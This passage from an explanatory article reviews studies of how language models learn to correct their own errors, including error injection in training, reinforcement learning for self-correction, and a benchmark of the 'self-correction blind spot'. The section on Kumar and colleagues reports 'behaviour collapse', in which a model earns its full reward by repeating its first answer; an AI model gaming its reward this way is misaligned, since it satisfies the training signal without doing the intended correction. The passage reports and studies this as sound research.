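All the models trained on the same amount of text, so those with more errors in their data trained on fewer problems. Up to a rate of 20%, crude errors worked about as well as carefully designed ones. The collapse at 50% probably comes from the false errors, which teach the model to retract correct steps. Simulated misspellings that are actually spelled correctly cause over-correction in the same way. A third method, which drew from all the quantities not yet mentioned in the solution, never exceeded 93.5%.

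These results seem to contradict those of Wu, Kapur and colleagues, but the studies differ in at least three ways that could explain it.

**Training stage.** Ye and colleagues also took a model that had trained only on correct solutions and fine-tuned it on solutions with designed errors, at a rate of 20%. They used LoRA, a cheap method that adjusts a relatively small number of weights. Accuracy ended up between 85.2% and 92.9%, depending on the settings, so there was little or no gain over 91.8%. Updating all the weights gave 96.9%, but this took as much text as the original pretraining. Wu, Kapur and colleagues only fine-tuned their models, and not for long. Their settings amount to 40,000 solutions, of which about 8,000 would contain errors. (They put the number of wrong steps at about 100,000, but these settings imply about 20,000.)

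In the school maths problems, the model corrects an error by choosing a different quantity, and sometimes several choices are right. In multiplication, it has to redo the calculation it just got wrong.

Ye and colleagues report how often the final answer was right, not how often the model corrected its own errors. Models trained with an error rate of 20% went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Some of the gain may therefore come from better first attempts, because the model can also learn from the injected errors which quantities aren't ready yet. The two studies' results differ less when only final answers are compared, since error injection also raised the Sudoku scores of Qwen and Llama by about 10 points.

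The school maths models also provide some evidence for the selection effect. Ye and colleagues trained a probe to read from a model's activations whether a quantity was ready. The probe was right 99% of the time overall, but only about 60% when the model had just made a mistake. The model had trained only on correct solutions, so injected errors played no part in this result. Its mistakes were concentrated where its internal information was poor.

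They then used a probe like this to make the model go back and sample again whenever the probe detected an error. On one set of hard problems, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%, compared with about 95% for a model pretrained on injected errors. The gain was much larger with a perfect error detector in place of the probe. An overall detection rate of 99% is less useful if the missing 1% includes many of the errors that matter.

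### Old errors and current ones

A model's own errors can also become a poor match. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, worked with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much larger model than those in the multiplication experiment. The model answered a difficult maths problem, was told there might be an error, and answered again. It received no feedback on whether its first answer was right.

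The supervised method collected the model's own answers and paired wrong ones with right ones. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the stored answers, and slightly better at correcting the original model's answers to new problems. But it got worse at correcting its own current answers. Training had changed the model, so the stored errors no longer matched the ones it made.

With reinforcement learning, the model generates both answers afresh throughout training. The last two columns give the share of all problems on which the second answer repaired or spoiled the first:

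| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The second answer improved on the first by 4.4 points after reinforcement learning and by 1.8 points after training on pairs. Most of the difference comes from less over-correction rather than more repairs. The comparison slightly understates how well the model trained with reinforcement learning repairs errors, because it had fewer wrong answers to fix. It repaired 14.5% of them, while the model trained on pairs repaired about 11% of its own.

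The results for programming are more striking. Kumar and colleagues tested how well models repair faulty programs written by an older model, PaLM 2, and how much they improve their own programs on a second attempt:

| Training | PaLM 2's programs repaired | Change in accuracy on own programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | +3.0 points |
| Pairs of wrong and right answers | 59.8% | −1.8 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.6% | +12.2 points |

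The two trained models were almost equally good at repairing PaLM 2's programs, but only one could improve its own, so a good score on another model's errors is evidently a poor guide to self-correction. HumanEval, the test of their own programs, has 164 problems, so the drop of 1.8 points is only three problems. The gain of 12.2 points is 20 problems, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Training on the model's current errors isn't enough either. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's first and second answers both improved, but the second was hardly better than the first. The reward didn't particularly encourage correction, because the model could earn all of it by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, which they call *behaviour collapse*.

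Their method avoids it in two stages. In the first, the model learns to improve its second answer while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. In the second, training rewards both answers and adds a bonus proportional to the change between them:

$$\text{bonus} = \alpha \times (\text{score of second answer} - \text{score of first answer})$$

The model receives a bonus for correcting a wrong answer and an extra penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Removing the first stage reduced the improvement between answers from 4.4 to 2.2 points, and removing the bonus reduced it to 2.6.

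A hybrid version kept the first stage but replaced reinforcement learning in the second with supervised training on the model's successful revisions, and it also reached only 2.2 points. So reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come partly from how it uses the model's errors, not just from those errors being current. Stored errors still have some use, since Kumar and colleagues found that adding old first answers to the reinforcement learning could help substantially when data was limited. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R*, also use reinforcement learning to teach models to check and correct themselves, and report that it works for three base models on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of test.

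### Correcting a user but not oneself

A model may also leave an error in place even though it knows better. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tests this by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the statement that the answer is 3 stands at the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The *self-correction blind spot* compares how often the model reaches the right answer in each case:

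$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in own reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in user's message})}$$

A blind spot of 0% means that the model does equally well whether the error is in the user's message or in its own reply, and 100% means that it never recovers from errors in its own reply. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 got 99.7% of very simple questions right when the error was in the user's message, but only 42.7% when it was in its own reply, a blind spot of 57%.

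Lack of knowledge can't explain this gap, because the error is the same in both cases. Tsui attributes the gap to the training data. People rarely write a mistake and correct it in the next sentence, and a typical example in ordinary fine-tuning data contains no words like "wait" or "however". In two large collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical example contains 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other.

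Tsui then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 5,306 examples from one of these collections, which reduced the blind spot by 76%. On school maths problems, the model recovered from at most 3% of the errors in its own replies before this training and 36% afterwards. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. But every answer in the test is wrong, so the test can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Abandoning right answers was Gemini's main problem before training.

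The fine-tuning used LoRA, which had failed to teach correction to the school maths models. The difference is probably that Llama's pretraining text, unlike theirs, contained many corrections, so Llama only had to learn to apply the skill to its own writing.

The 64.5% figure comes from injected and collected errors. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models could have corrected the errors they caught but hadn't, so the blind spot does exist for real errors. But they missed around nine in ten even when the errors seemed to come from someone else. The selection effect predicts this, since the errors a model makes are mostly ones it has trouble detecting. Most of these failures may therefore be due to missing knowledge, which a habit of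 saying "wait" won't supply.

Imitation can also reduce the blind spot. Two Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 600,000 solutions from a reasoning model had a blind spot 84% smaller than the models they were compared with. The solutions included mistakes that the reasoning model had made and corrected as it went along. These mistakes were real and, unlike randomly placed errors, arose where that model found the problem hard. But Tsui tested the Llama models on errors inserted into their replies, and the multiplication experiment shows how far performance can drop when a model has to correct errors it made itself.
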